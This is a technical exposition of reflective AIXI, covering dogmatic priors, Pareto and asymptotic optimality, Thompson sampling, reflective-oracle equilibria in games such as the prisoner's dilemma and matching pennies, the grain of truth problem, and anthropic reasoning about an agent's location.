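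As long as the agent follows π, both parts give the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights stay at 1 − ε and ε. Following π has the same value in both parts. Departing from π is worth 0 in the first part and at most 1 in the second, so at most ε overall. The action of π is therefore the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing exceeds ε. If that value falls below ε, the agent may depart from π.

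This exception also makes the theorem compatible with the earlier result that no oracle machine computes a deterministic optimal policy for the reflective mixture, because the value of π eventually drops below ε in the environment used to prove that result.

Leike and Hutter give examples of how dogmatism can hurt an agent. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the policy π predicts every third bit correctly and the others wrong. An agent that is dogmatic about π gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing gets 1/2. In a bandit problem (a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts), a dogmatic agent can get stuck on any arm that gives some reward.

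The dogmatic prior is a universal prior, and choosing a particular universal machine can produce it. Solomonoff induction still predicts well after such a choice because a new machine changes the weights only by a constant factor. With ε = 0.1, every hypothesis keeps at least a tenth of its old weight, a loss of at most about 3.3 bits. The bound on the predictor's total squared error then rises by at most ½ · ln 10, or about 1.15, over the entire infinite sequence. By contrast, the agent in the example above loses 0.7 reward in every cycle from the same change. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, and that it is a theory of intelligence relative to the universal machine.

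One suggestion is to treat machines that produce dogmatic priors as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require short translations between the chosen machine and a reference machine. But the dogmatic machine's translation is only about log₂(1/ε) bits long in the direction that matters for ε, and the reference machine would still have to be chosen.

### Dogmatic priors in the reflective class

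Leike and colleagues apply the dogmatic-prior theorem to reflective agents that play matching pennies. The theorem they cite concerns the ordinary class of environments, but its proof also works for the reflective class. An oracle machine can sample from the completed mixture ξ̄ while checking the agent's actions against π, so the punishing environment is in the class and the prior may give it any weight. The policy π may now also use the oracle, but it must be deterministic, because the environment could not always tell whether the agent had departed from a randomised policy.

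The weights in the proof should add up to 1. Leike and Hutter's original construction uses weights 1/2 and ε/2, which leave almost half of the total missing. In the reflective setting, the oracle would determine the missing part's predictions, which could include large rewards for departing from π. The weights 1 − ε and ε avoid this, provided that the weights inside ξ̄ also add up to 1.

The same paper gives a second bad prior, the *indifference prior*, which makes every policy optimal for agents with a finite lifetime of m cycles. For two actions, it replaces each environment with 2^m versions of equal weight, one for each string of m bits. Each version flips the agent's actions wherever its string has a 1. Whatever the agent does, the resulting actions are uniformly distributed, so its choices don't affect the predicted percepts.

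This construction also works for oracle machines. Under this prior, every query in reflective AIXI's action rule is an exact tie, so the oracle is free to answer either way, and its answers determine the agent's entire behaviour.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as the value it achieves from the start, averaged over all environments with their prior weights:

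Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν before anything has happened. This average equals the value of π in the Bayesian mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, provided that the measure and the agent use the same prior. The result is close to a restatement of the definition of AIXI. An older criterion, *balanced Pareto optimality*, turns out to be equivalent to a maximal score.

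For the reflective agent, this holds exactly if the prior weights add up to 1. Otherwise, the agent maximises an average that also includes whatever the oracle fills in for the missing weight.

Leike and Hutter then vary the prior. They prove that:

- an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score under the original prior;
- if we fix AIXI and change the prior in the measure instead, AIXI can score below any ε while some other policy scores above 1 − ε;
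- every computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum under some prior.

The first proof starts from the policy that minimises expected reward. A finite table of its actions for the first k cycles gives a computable policy with almost the same expected reward, because discounting means later cycles add little. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow that table. The second proof needs only the heaven-and-hell environment, arranged so that AIXI's first action leads to hell. The third also uses a dogmatic prior.

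The first and third arguments, along with the dogmatic prior, transfer to the reflective class. The second has a small gap because it assumes a deterministic agent. If reflective AIXI faces a tie in the first cycle and the oracle breaks it with a fair coin flip, the agent ends up in hell only half the time in this environment. The argument still works if the environment assumes a first action that the agent takes with certainty.

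### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, and Leike later extended the proof to policies that randomise.

If some policy ρ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one, the two policies would have to differ after some history that both can produce. Let α be an action that π takes more often than ρ after the shortest such history, say with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. Some environment produces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes α and reward 0 forever if it does not. Policy π earns more than ρ in this environment, so ρ does not dominate π.

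The environment is computable even if π and ρ are not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. The thesis version of the theorem therefore covers any class that includes all computable environments. The reflective class includes them under every reflective oracle, so the theorem applies unchanged. Reflective AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always takes the first action on its list.

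### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, its value converges to the best achievable value on the histories that the policy itself produces. This criterion does not depend on the prior, and it allows any finite amount of bad behaviour at the beginning. AIXI can fail to meet it even without a contrived prior such as the dogmatic prior.

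Laurent Orseau proved that, for any prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, the Bayes-optimal agent fails to be asymptotically optimal in some computable environment. Leike presents the proof using an environment μ with two actions, α and β. The action β gives a reward of 1/2. Taking α in cycle t starts a detour that gives a reward of 0 until at most a fraction 1/t of the discounted future remains.

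Suppose the agent takes the detour infinitely often. Each time, its true value is at most 1/t, so by on-policy convergence its own estimate must also tend to zero at those moments. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight w. In μ the agent could collect 1/2 forever by taking β, so it must estimate the best achievable value as at least w/2. This contradicts the estimate tending to zero, so after some cycle t₀ the agent never takes α again.

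Suppose a second environment agrees with μ until t₀, and α gives reward 1 forever after that. The agent sees the same percepts as in μ, takes the same actions, and receives 1/2 per cycle when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. At some point further exploration no longer seems worthwhile to the agent, so it misses any later change.

The proof uses only on-policy convergence and the presence of all computable environments, so the reflective agent fails as well. Reflective AIXI may break ties randomly, so the cycle in which it stops exploring can vary between runs. For any p < 1, we can still choose t₀ late enough that the agent has stopped exploring by then with probability at least p. The loss of 1/2 per cycle then also occurs with probability at least p.

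Bayes-optimal agents do better in narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if its hypotheses are all ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes (worlds with finitely many states, each of which the agent can always reach again) and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Exploration then takes up a vanishing share of the future it cares about. This result does not apply to reflective AIXI, whose class also contains worlds where the agent cannot return to some states.

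### Thompson sampling

The repair is to make the agent explore more than its own prior recommends. *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality, does this by acting on a random hypothesis. In Leike's version the agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment ρ from the posterior.
2. Follow an optimal policy for ρ until only a small share ε of the discount weight remains, counted from the cycle of the draw.

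The share ε shrinks towards zero over time. With the discount of 0.9 per cycle, the agent follows each draw for 44 cycles at ε = 0.01 and for 66 cycles at ε = 0.001. It has to persist because some discoveries take many steps in a row, and it would learn nothing by stopping halfway.

In the trap example, the dogmatic prior gives weight 0.02 to the hypothesis that testing leads to reward 1 forever. Reflective AIXI averages over its hypotheses by weight and stays instead of testing. A Thompson sampler draws this hypothesis once in 50 draws on average, and then acts as if it were certainly true. The chance that it still hasn't tested after 200 draws is 0.98²⁰⁰, about 2%. If ε starts at 0.01, 50 draws take at least 2,200 cycles, but once the agent tests, it finds the better action and keeps taking it.

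Leike proves that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. For every μ in the class, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value tends to zero:

E[V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)] → 0,

where the expectation is over the histories h that the agent π produces in μ. This allows the agent to make large mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rare. If the gap were 1/2 with probability 1/t in cycle t, independently in each cycle, the expected gap would tend to zero, although the mistakes would never end.

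The proof uses the agent's randomness to turn on-policy learning into learning about alternatives. Every environment that keeps some posterior weight has a positive chance of being drawn, so its optimal policy is part of what the agent might do. The agent's forecasts for its own behaviour become accurate, and this eventually forces the plausible environments to agree about those policies too. Suppose the drawn environment ρ and the true environment μ agree to within δ on the value of the policies that are optimal for each. Then

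best value in μ ≤ value in ρ of μ's optimal policy + δ

≤ best value in ρ + δ

≤ value in μ of ρ's optimal policy + 2δ.

So the agent's policy is within 2δ of optimal in the true environment. The theorem requires only a countable class and a positive prior over it. The reflective class meets both conditions, so the theorem applies to it.

A stronger guarantee, that the gap tends to zero with probability one, fails for this version. Leike gives an environment where the sampler must keep checking whether a path has opened and loses a fixed amount of reward with each check. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy can achieve the stronger guarantee in all computable environments.

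### What the extra exploration costs

If the trap in the example is real, the Thompson sampler enters it with probability one. Staying provides no evidence about testing, so the chance of testing remains 0.02 per draw until the agent tests, after which it earns nothing. Reflective AIXI would have earned 0.3 forever. The sampler still counts as asymptotically optimal, because once it is in the trap the best achievable value is also zero. Leike and Hutter raise this objection against a closely related criterion, and doubt that it is a good definition of optimal behaviour.

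Thompson sampling can also explore wastefully even when no action is dangerous. Suppose an agent has 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Over 100 cycles, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps playing the first machine and earns 1 less in total than it would on the best machine. A Thompson sampler that draws a new hypothesis every cycle tries about half of the other machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 50 less.

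The reflective class makes it possible to reduce such losses, though not to avoid traps. Since ξ̄ is itself in the class, the prior can give it an extra weight of 0.99. This leaves the mixture unchanged, so the data never change the weight of ξ̄. The sampler then acts like reflective AIXI in 99% of its draws and explores in the rest. It is still asymptotically optimal in mean, but it may take a hundred times as long to converge.

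Better results hold in environments that Leike calls *recoverable*, where the value lost by behaving badly until cycle t and then switching to the optimal policy tends to zero as t grows. In these environments, with a suitable discount function, asymptotic optimality in mean implies that the average reward lost per cycle tends to zero. The discount of 0.9 makes recoverability hard to satisfy because the agent always looks about equally far ahead, so the time it has to recover doesn't grow. Discounting that flattens over time makes the condition easier to satisfy.

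### Thompson sampling with the oracle

Leike and colleagues state that the Thompson sampling policy is computable with a reflective oracle. If the prior weights are computable and add up to 1, a machine with the oracle can draw an environment from the posterior and apply the action rule from the previous section to it.

But a policy must choose its action from the history alone, and the history does not record which environment the agent drew. A machine can get around this by rejection sampling:

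1. Draw an environment from the posterior as it stood at the start of the current stretch.
2. Replay the optimal policy for this environment over the cycles since then. If any action differs from the one in the history, discard the draw and start again.
3. If all actions match, take the optimal action for the present cycle.

On any history that the agent can produce, this procedure halts with probability one and gives each action the correct probability. On other histories it may run forever, and the oracle then supplies an action. With weights such as 2^-K, the draw itself could run forever, and the oracle would choose some of the agent's actions arbitrarily.

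With a limit-computable oracle, the Thompson sampling policy is limit computable as well. Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson samplers belong to the class of strategies that players in their games consider, so an agent can face other Thompson samplers and still have a grain of truth.

| Property | AIXI | Reflective AIXI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal under its own prior | holds by definition | holds, with random choices in ties; computable with the oracle | Leike and colleagues |
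| Learns the value of its own policy | holds | holds; proved | Leike; Leike and colleagues |
| Pareto optimal | holds, but so does every policy | the same; proved, since the class contains all computable environments | Leike and Hutter; Leike |
| Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | holds only relative to its own prior | the same, if the prior weights add up to 1 | Leike and Hutter |
| Performs well whatever the universal machine | fails, through dogmatic priors | fails; the proof carries over | Leike and Hutter; Leike and colleagues |
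| Asymptotically optimal | fails for every universal prior | fails; the proof carries over, with a probability close to 1 in place of certainty | Leike |
| Thompson sampling over the same class is asymptotically optimal in mean | holds | holds; computable with the oracle | Leike; Leike and colleagues |

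## What reflective AIXI does when the environment contains copies of it

Reflective AIXI gives positive weight to environments that run its own program. In the simplest case, the agent already knows its environment, and that environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history. The copy makes its own independent oracle calls. The agent has nothing to learn, so its behaviour follows from the action rule and the two conditions on the oracle.

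### Three one-step games against a copy

Under the action rule, the agent takes α if the oracle returns 1 on (T, h, 1/2), where T outputs 1 with probability (V\*(hα) − V\*(hβ) + 1)/2 after the history h. The copy makes the same query. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, the agent and the copy each take α with probability q, so the values of the agent's actions depend on q. We need to find the values of q that are consistent with the action values they produce.

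T and the environment refer to each other's code, but they don't simulate each other endlessly, because each only queries the oracle about the other.

Three one-cycle games show what can happen. The third is a prisoner's dilemma in which α means cooperate and β means defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The payoffs in the table are divided by 5 to keep rewards between 0 and 1.

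| Game | Expected reward of α | Expected reward of β | T outputs 1 with probability | Consistent q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 for differing from the copy | 1 − q | q | 1 − q | 1/2 |
| Reward 1 for matching the copy | q | 1 − q | q | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6q | 0.2 + 0.8q | 0.4 − 0.1q | 0 |

In the differing game, if q is above 1/2, the copy probably takes α, so β is better. T then outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must return 0 and q must be 0, which is a contradiction. If q is below 1/2, then by the same argument q must be 1, which is also a contradiction. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so the agent and the copy both flip a fair coin, and each has an expected reward of 1/2.

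Two players who could agree in advance would do better, since one could take α and the other β. That is also a Nash equilibrium, but an agent and its exact copy can't reach it in one step, because they send the same query and so have the same q. If the environment instead runs a rewritten version of the agent that computes the same values with a different machine T′, the oracle may return 1 for T and 0 for T′, and both players then get a reward of 1.

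Repeating the game also removes the restriction if each player sees the result of each cycle. Once their coin flips differ, the agent and the copy have different histories, and the oracle may return 1 for one history and 0 for the other from then on. If each player discounts by 0.9 per cycle, each can expect a value of 0.91 from the start, compared with 0.5 if they flip coins forever.

In the matching game, T outputs 1 with the probability q that the oracle returns 1, so T behaves like the machine that copies the oracle's answer about itself. If the copy is certain to take α, the agent should take α, and the same holds for β. If the copy flips a fair coin, both actions are worth 1/2 and the agent may also flip a coin. The definition of a reflective oracle allows all three outcomes.

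In the prisoner's dilemma, β is worth 0.2 + 0.2q more than α, so it is better for every q. T therefore outputs 1 with probability at most 0.4, so the oracle must return 0 and both players defect. Each gets 1 in the original payoffs, but would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Why the agent defects against its copy

The oracle's answer in the prisoner's dilemma is definite, so the agent and the copy always act alike. The agent still computes the value of cooperating as if the copy's action would stay the same whatever the agent did. Fallenstein and colleagues deliberately built their game-playing agents this way, and they identify the approach as *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes. To evaluate an action, such an agent replaces its own output with that action and leaves the rest of the world program, including any other agents, unchanged.

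Reflective AIXI does the same because its environments take actions as input. The environment's program runs the copy with separate oracle calls, which the agent's action cannot affect. An agent that treated its own action as evidence about the copy would compare a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1 and might cooperate.

*Reflective oracles and superationality*, a forum post, starts from the result that agents with reflective oracles reach Nash equilibria and asks whether they can do better. Using the oracle does not force agents to defect. For example, a program can cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise cooperate with the probability that the oracle gives for its opponent cooperating. If it meets a copy of itself, its probability p of cooperating satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε) · p, so p = 1. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε.

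This program is a policy that uses the oracle, but it does not maximise expected reward with the opponent's action held fixed. Reflective AIXI would defect against it, and the program would then cooperate only with probability ε.

### The choice of oracle is a choice of equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in one-step games between agents of this kind, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries the agents send. Every reflective oracle therefore leads to an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has a reflective oracle that produces it. Each player has its own machine, so these include equilibria in which the players act differently.

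The agents cannot influence which equilibrium the oracle selects. Suppose matching on α gives each agent a reward of 1 and matching on β gives 0.5. The consistent values of q are then 1, 0 and 1/3, with expected rewards of 1, 0.5 and 1/3 for each agent, respectively. Under an oracle with q = 0, both agents take β forever, even though both know that α would be better for both. Neither is making a mistake, because an agent that switched to α while the other stayed on β would get 0.

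The connection also holds in the other direction. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of queries about machines that call the oracle only on queries in the set, with a fixed limit on the number of calls each machine makes. They turn this set into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to the queries. Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of returning 1. A machine may call the oracle several times and get independent results, so each main player also needs copies that play 1 with the same probability. A variant of matching pennies against auxiliary players forces the copies to match that probability.

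For the machine that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if its copy player plays 0, and nothing otherwise. If the copy player plays 1 with probability s, playing 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − s. The main player must also play 1 with probability s, so the only equilibrium is s = 1/2, which is the oracle's answer for this machine. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find reflective answers for such a finite set.

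### Longer games between agents that know each other

Leike and colleagues extend the result to games of unlimited length. They consider agents that each know the game and every other agent's policy, and that act optimally given this knowledge. They state that optimal policies of this kind exist, even though each depends on the others, and that oracle machines can compute them.

Wyeth and colleagues prove this with the recursion theorem. They describe an algorithm that takes the programs of the game and of all the players and returns the program of a best response for player i. Player i's program then applies this algorithm to a list of programs that includes its own. Every step halts, because the action rule always halts, so each program is a best response to the others. The players do not search for an equilibrium, since the oracle's answers already contain one.

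The resulting equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, so each player also acts optimally after histories that never occur. With a limit-computable oracle, the policies are limit computable too.

A repeated game can have equilibria that the one-step game lacks, and the oracle's answers again determine which one is played. Suppose that an agent and its copy repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, see each other's actions, and discount by 0.9 per cycle. The oracle's answers may make both cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. Before any defection, cooperating is worth 3, while defecting is worth 0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.4. After a defection, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating once is worth 0.9, so these answers are consistent after every history. Answers that make both defect from the start are also consistent, because defecting is again worth 1 and cooperating once 0.9. The agents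 never treat their own action as evidence, and they cooperate only because the copy will respond to what they do.

### The subjective environment and the grain of truth problem

An agent usually does not know the other agents' policies and has to learn them. In the general setting, n agents act at the same time in each cycle. The game takes all n actions and returns a percept to each agent. Each agent sees only its own actions and percepts.

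An agent's *subjective environment* is the game and the other agents, treated as a single environment. For example, if player 2 in matching pennies always takes α, player 1's subjective environment gives a reward of 1 after α and 0 after β. When an agent can't see everything, its subjective environment averages over the other agents' possible histories, weighted by their probability given what the agent has seen.

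This environment must not depend on the agent's own policy, or the agent could not compare policies within it. Wyeth and colleagues check this by writing out the conditional probability of the next percept. The agent's own action probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

A Bayesian agent learns its subjective environment if its prior gives that environment positive weight. Game theorists call this weight a *grain of truth*, after 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs over that class. Hutter listed it as an open problem in 2009.

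A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium includes a best response for each player, but the players then have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable and has no dominant mixture, so players usually can't put a useful prior on it.

The reflective class solves the problem in three steps:

1. If the game is computable and the other agents' policies are oracle machines, an oracle machine can compute the agent's subjective environment. It needs only finite sums and products of probabilities that it can estimate to any precision. The subjective environment is therefore in the reflective class.
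2. The mixture ξ̄ over this class is an oracle machine and dominates every member of the class.
3. An oracle machine can compute the optimal policy for ξ̄, so the policy can itself be part of another agent's subjective environment.

Step 3 makes the class large enough for step 1 to apply to games between Bayesian agents. Each agent gives positive weight to a world that contains the others. Leike and colleagues state this as a corollary. The agents must all use the same oracle, but they don't need to know that the others exist or how many there are.

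Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two forms of the property. In the weaker form, every event that has positive probability in the true subjective environment also has positive probability under the agent's beliefs. In the strong form, the agent's list of environments includes the true one, with an explicit positive weight. Bayesian players in a known game need only the weaker form, but Thompson sampling needs the strong form because it draws environments from the list.

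### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat the same one-step game forever. Each player sees everyone's actions and knows its own payoffs, but not the other players' strategies. It holds independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy and plays a best response to those beliefs. Their theorem requires the weaker form of the grain of truth.

Its conclusion is that, for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which the players act much as they would in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. "Much as" means that, with high probability, the forecasts for the rest of the game are close to the equilibrium's.

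Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that this theorem applies immediately to their class. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They attribute this to its focus on unknown games, which require Thompson sampling rather than Bayes-optimal play. The 2016 paper gives no proof for the repeated game and does not explicitly construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. It also states that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which the theorem does not require.

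The 2025 paper, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, fills these gaps. Wyeth announced it in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* as essentially a journal version of the 2016 paper, though no journal had published it yet.

The class of strategies consists of the completions of all oracle machines, which now read a player's history and return an action. A machine like the reflective predictor gives a mixture strategy ζ that belongs to this class and dominates every strategy in it. Each player believes that every opponent independently plays ζ. An oracle machine can compute a best response to this belief in the known game, so that response is in the class and ζ dominates that response. If all players choose such best responses, their beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

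The two papers also reach different conclusions. Leike and colleagues claimed that each player's policy eventually becomes an *ε-best response*, meaning it does within ε of the best possible against the actual opponents. Wyeth and colleagues claim only that the players act as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

Player 2 gets 1 for playing L and 0 for playing R, whatever player 1 does, so it always plays L. Player 1 can hold or raise. If player 2 plays L, player 1 gets 0.5 for holding and 1 for raising. If player 2 plays R, player 1 gets 0 either way. Player 1 doesn't know player 2's payoffs, and gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that player 2 will switch to R forever after the first raise.

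With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, player 1 expects at most 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.19 from raising and at least 0.45 from holding, so it holds forever. The hypothesis never loses weight because it predicts every L correctly. The value of player 1's policy stays 0.5 below that of the best response. But the players act as they would in a true Nash equilibrium where player 2 would carry out the threat. Player 2 loses nothing by making the threat in that equilibrium, because player 1 never raises. So Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion holds, but the stronger claim fails.

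Player 1 would rule out this threat if it knew player 2's payoffs and knew that player 2 was Bayesian. Leike and colleagues required this kind of knowledge, but the theorem doesn't assume it.

### Matching pennies with known rules

In matching pennies, player 1 gets 1 if the two actions match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. A player who knows the rules can always expect at least 1/2 per cycle, because if it believes the opponent will take α with probability f, its better action wins with probability f or 1 − f, whichever is larger.

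By on-policy convergence, the player's true value approaches the value it expects, so in the long run it can't stay below 1/2 by any fixed amount. The two players' rewards add up to 1 in every cycle, so if both discount in the same way, both values must converge to 1/2.

The players also have to randomise, but a Bayes-optimal player randomises only if its two actions have exactly equal expected value. Suppose both players care only about the next reward. Each gives weight 0.9 to the other's actual policy and weight 0.1 to other hypotheses, which together give α probability 0.7. If player 2 takes α with probability b, player 1 forecasts α with probability 0.9b + 0.07.

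If this forecast were above 1/2, player 1 would take α for certain. Player 2 would then forecast α with probability 0.97 and take β for certain, which would lower player 1's forecast to 0.07, a contradiction. A forecast below 1/2 leads to a contradiction by the same reasoning, so the forecast must be exactly 1/2, which gives b = 0.478. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 also takes α with probability 0.478. As the weights on the actual policies approach 1, both probabilities approach 1/2.

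Wyeth and colleagues state this limit for players whose discount factor is close to 0. These players approximately play the equilibrium of the one-step game, which is to flip a fair coin. More patient players converge towards an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Why the known impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar showed that, in a broad range of repeated games, no class of policies can have four properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues list them as follows:

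- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: simple changes to a policy, such as renaming the actions, give another policy in the class.
- *Purity*: for every policy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- *Consistency*: each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

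The reflective class has learnability, caution and symmetry, and consistency, but it lacks purity. To show that it lacks purity, Wyeth and colleagues list all oracle machines as T₁, T₂, T₃, ... and define a policy that in cycle t queries the oracle for Tₜ's action and does the opposite. If Tₜ is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in cycle t. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

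Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle, which arises when a small random real number is added to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies. With probability one, the two actions are then never tied, so rational players don't randomise. But if neither randomises, each could predict the other and exploit the prediction, so at least one fails to learn or to act rationally.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs here can't be arbitrary real numbers, because the class is countable. They add that the oracle completes the looping machines in the players' mixtures, which gives it enough influence over the values to make them exactly equal.

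The example above suggests that the players' own probabilities can also adjust. Suppose player 1 now gets 0.96 for matching on β and still gets 1 for matching on α. Its actions are then tied when its forecast for α is 0.490 instead of 0.5. The only consistent oracle answers make player 2 take α with probability 0.466, down from 0.478. Player 1's actions are tied again because its forecast depends on player 2's actual policy, which the oracle determines together with player 1's.

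### Bayesian players in an unknown game

The convergence result can fail if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies between two agents who know neither the rules nor that they have an opponent. Each agent has a prior over the whole reflective class.

Suppose player 1 repeats α, α, β forever and player 2 always takes α. Player 1 wins two cycles out of three, so the average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Under a universal prior, each agent's estimate of its own value converges to about its average reward. Both estimates therefore stay above some fixed ε > 0 in every cycle.

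By Leike and Hutter's theorem, each agent then follows its policy forever if it has a suitable dogmatic prior, one that gives high probability to a reward of 0 forever after any departure from that policy.

The outcome is far from an equilibrium, because Player 1 would win every cycle if it always took α, and Player 2 would win every cycle if it repeated β, β, α. Neither would suffer lasting harm from testing another action, because the punishment exists only in their priors.

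Both agents have a grain of truth, so this assumption alone does not lead to equilibrium. If player 2 knew that it was playing matching pennies, it would expect at least 1/2 from some policy whatever it believed about its opponent, so it could not settle for 1/3. Because it doesn't know the rules, its prior can assign any reward to an action that it never takes. Leike and colleagues conclude that proving a meaningful convergence result for Bayesian agents in unknown games requires further assumptions on the prior.

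### Thompson sampling players

The remedy is the same as for a single agent. Leike and colleagues consider any game that an oracle machine can compute, and any oracle-computable policies that are asymptotically optimal in mean over the reflective class. Their conclusion is that, for every ε > 0 and every player i,

the probability that player i's policy is an ε-best response in cycle t tends to 1 as t → ∞.

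Player i's policy is an ε-best response after a history if its value from then on is less than ε below the optimal value in the player's subjective environment. Thompson sampling qualifies if the prior weights are computable and sum to 1. So with a limit-computable oracle, there are limit-computable policies for which the conclusion holds in every computable game.

Player i's subjective environment is in the reflective class, so the expected gap between the optimal value and the player's value tends to zero. The gap is never negative, so the probability that it is at least ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001 in some cycle and ε is 0.05, the player falls short of an ε-best response with probability at most 0.02. For two such players, the probability that at least one falls short is at most 0.04. These bounds tend to zero as the expected gaps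 do, so the probability that all players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium tends to 1.

In matching pennies, a best response is always worth at least 1/2. Thompson samplers with the same discount function therefore eventually get close to 1/2 each with high probability, and can't stay locked at 2/3 and 1/3.

The theorem shares the limits of asymptotic optimality for a single agent. The players may keep making mistakes forever as long as these become rare, and players whose early experiments have destroyed all future rewards still count as in equilibrium. The equilibrium is also not subgame perfect, because agents generally don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach. Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable for agents that don't know their environment.

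The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, it allows both permanent defection and cooperation that each player sustains by threatening to defect.

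## What reflective AIXI believes when several simulated copies share its history

In the games against a copy, the agent knew which player's rewards it would receive. An agent that still has to learn its environment may not know this. A world can contain many places where a reasoner has received the same percepts, and the agent can't tell from its history which place is its own. The prior still assigns a probability to each place, because a hypothesis in the reflective class is a program that outputs this agent's next percept. A program that does this by simulating a whole world must also specify which place in it supplies the percepts.

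A 2018 forum post applied this to several puzzles in *anthropic* reasoning, which deals with evidence about one's own existence and place in the world. Its author assumed that the shortest programs of this kind first describe a world and then a place in it, and assumed how many bits it takes to specify each place. The author says they cannot prove these assumptions, and all the probabilities in the puzzles below depend on them.

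### The cost of specifying a location

Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of the universe makes no predictions for an observer until it includes the observer's location. He therefore scores a theory by the length of the program that generates the universe plus the length of the program that extracts the observer's data from it. He estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick the Sun out of all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick the Earth out of eight planets, and 33 bits to pick one person out of seven billion.

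Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so these 111 bits reduce it by a factor of 2¹¹¹. But every hypothesis that places the agent among billions of people on one of many planets needs about the same number of extra bits, and the agent's beliefs depend only on the hypotheses' relative weights.

If we didn't count the bits needed to locate our universe in a program's output, we would favor a useless theory. A program only a few lines long can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But to predict anything, we need to know where that record begins, and writing down the position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

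Hutter's observer only records, like a video camera. Reflective AIXI also acts, so its hypotheses must feed the agent's actions into the world at the chosen place.

### The incubator

*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, the machine makes a single room, whose occupant has a black beard. On heads, it makes that room and a second one, whose occupant has a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and the occupants know the rules. How confident should an occupant be that the coin landed tails while his room is dark, and how confident should he be once the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black?

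Let E be the number of bits needed to describe the machine and its world. One more bit specifies how the coin lands. If it lands heads, another bit specifies the room.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Weight in the dark | Weight after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, the only room | E + 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Heads, black-bearded man | E + 2 | 25% | 33% |
| Heads, white-bearded man | E + 2 | 25% | 0% |

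The black beard rules out the last hypothesis, and the remaining weights of 50 and 25 give tails a probability of two thirds.

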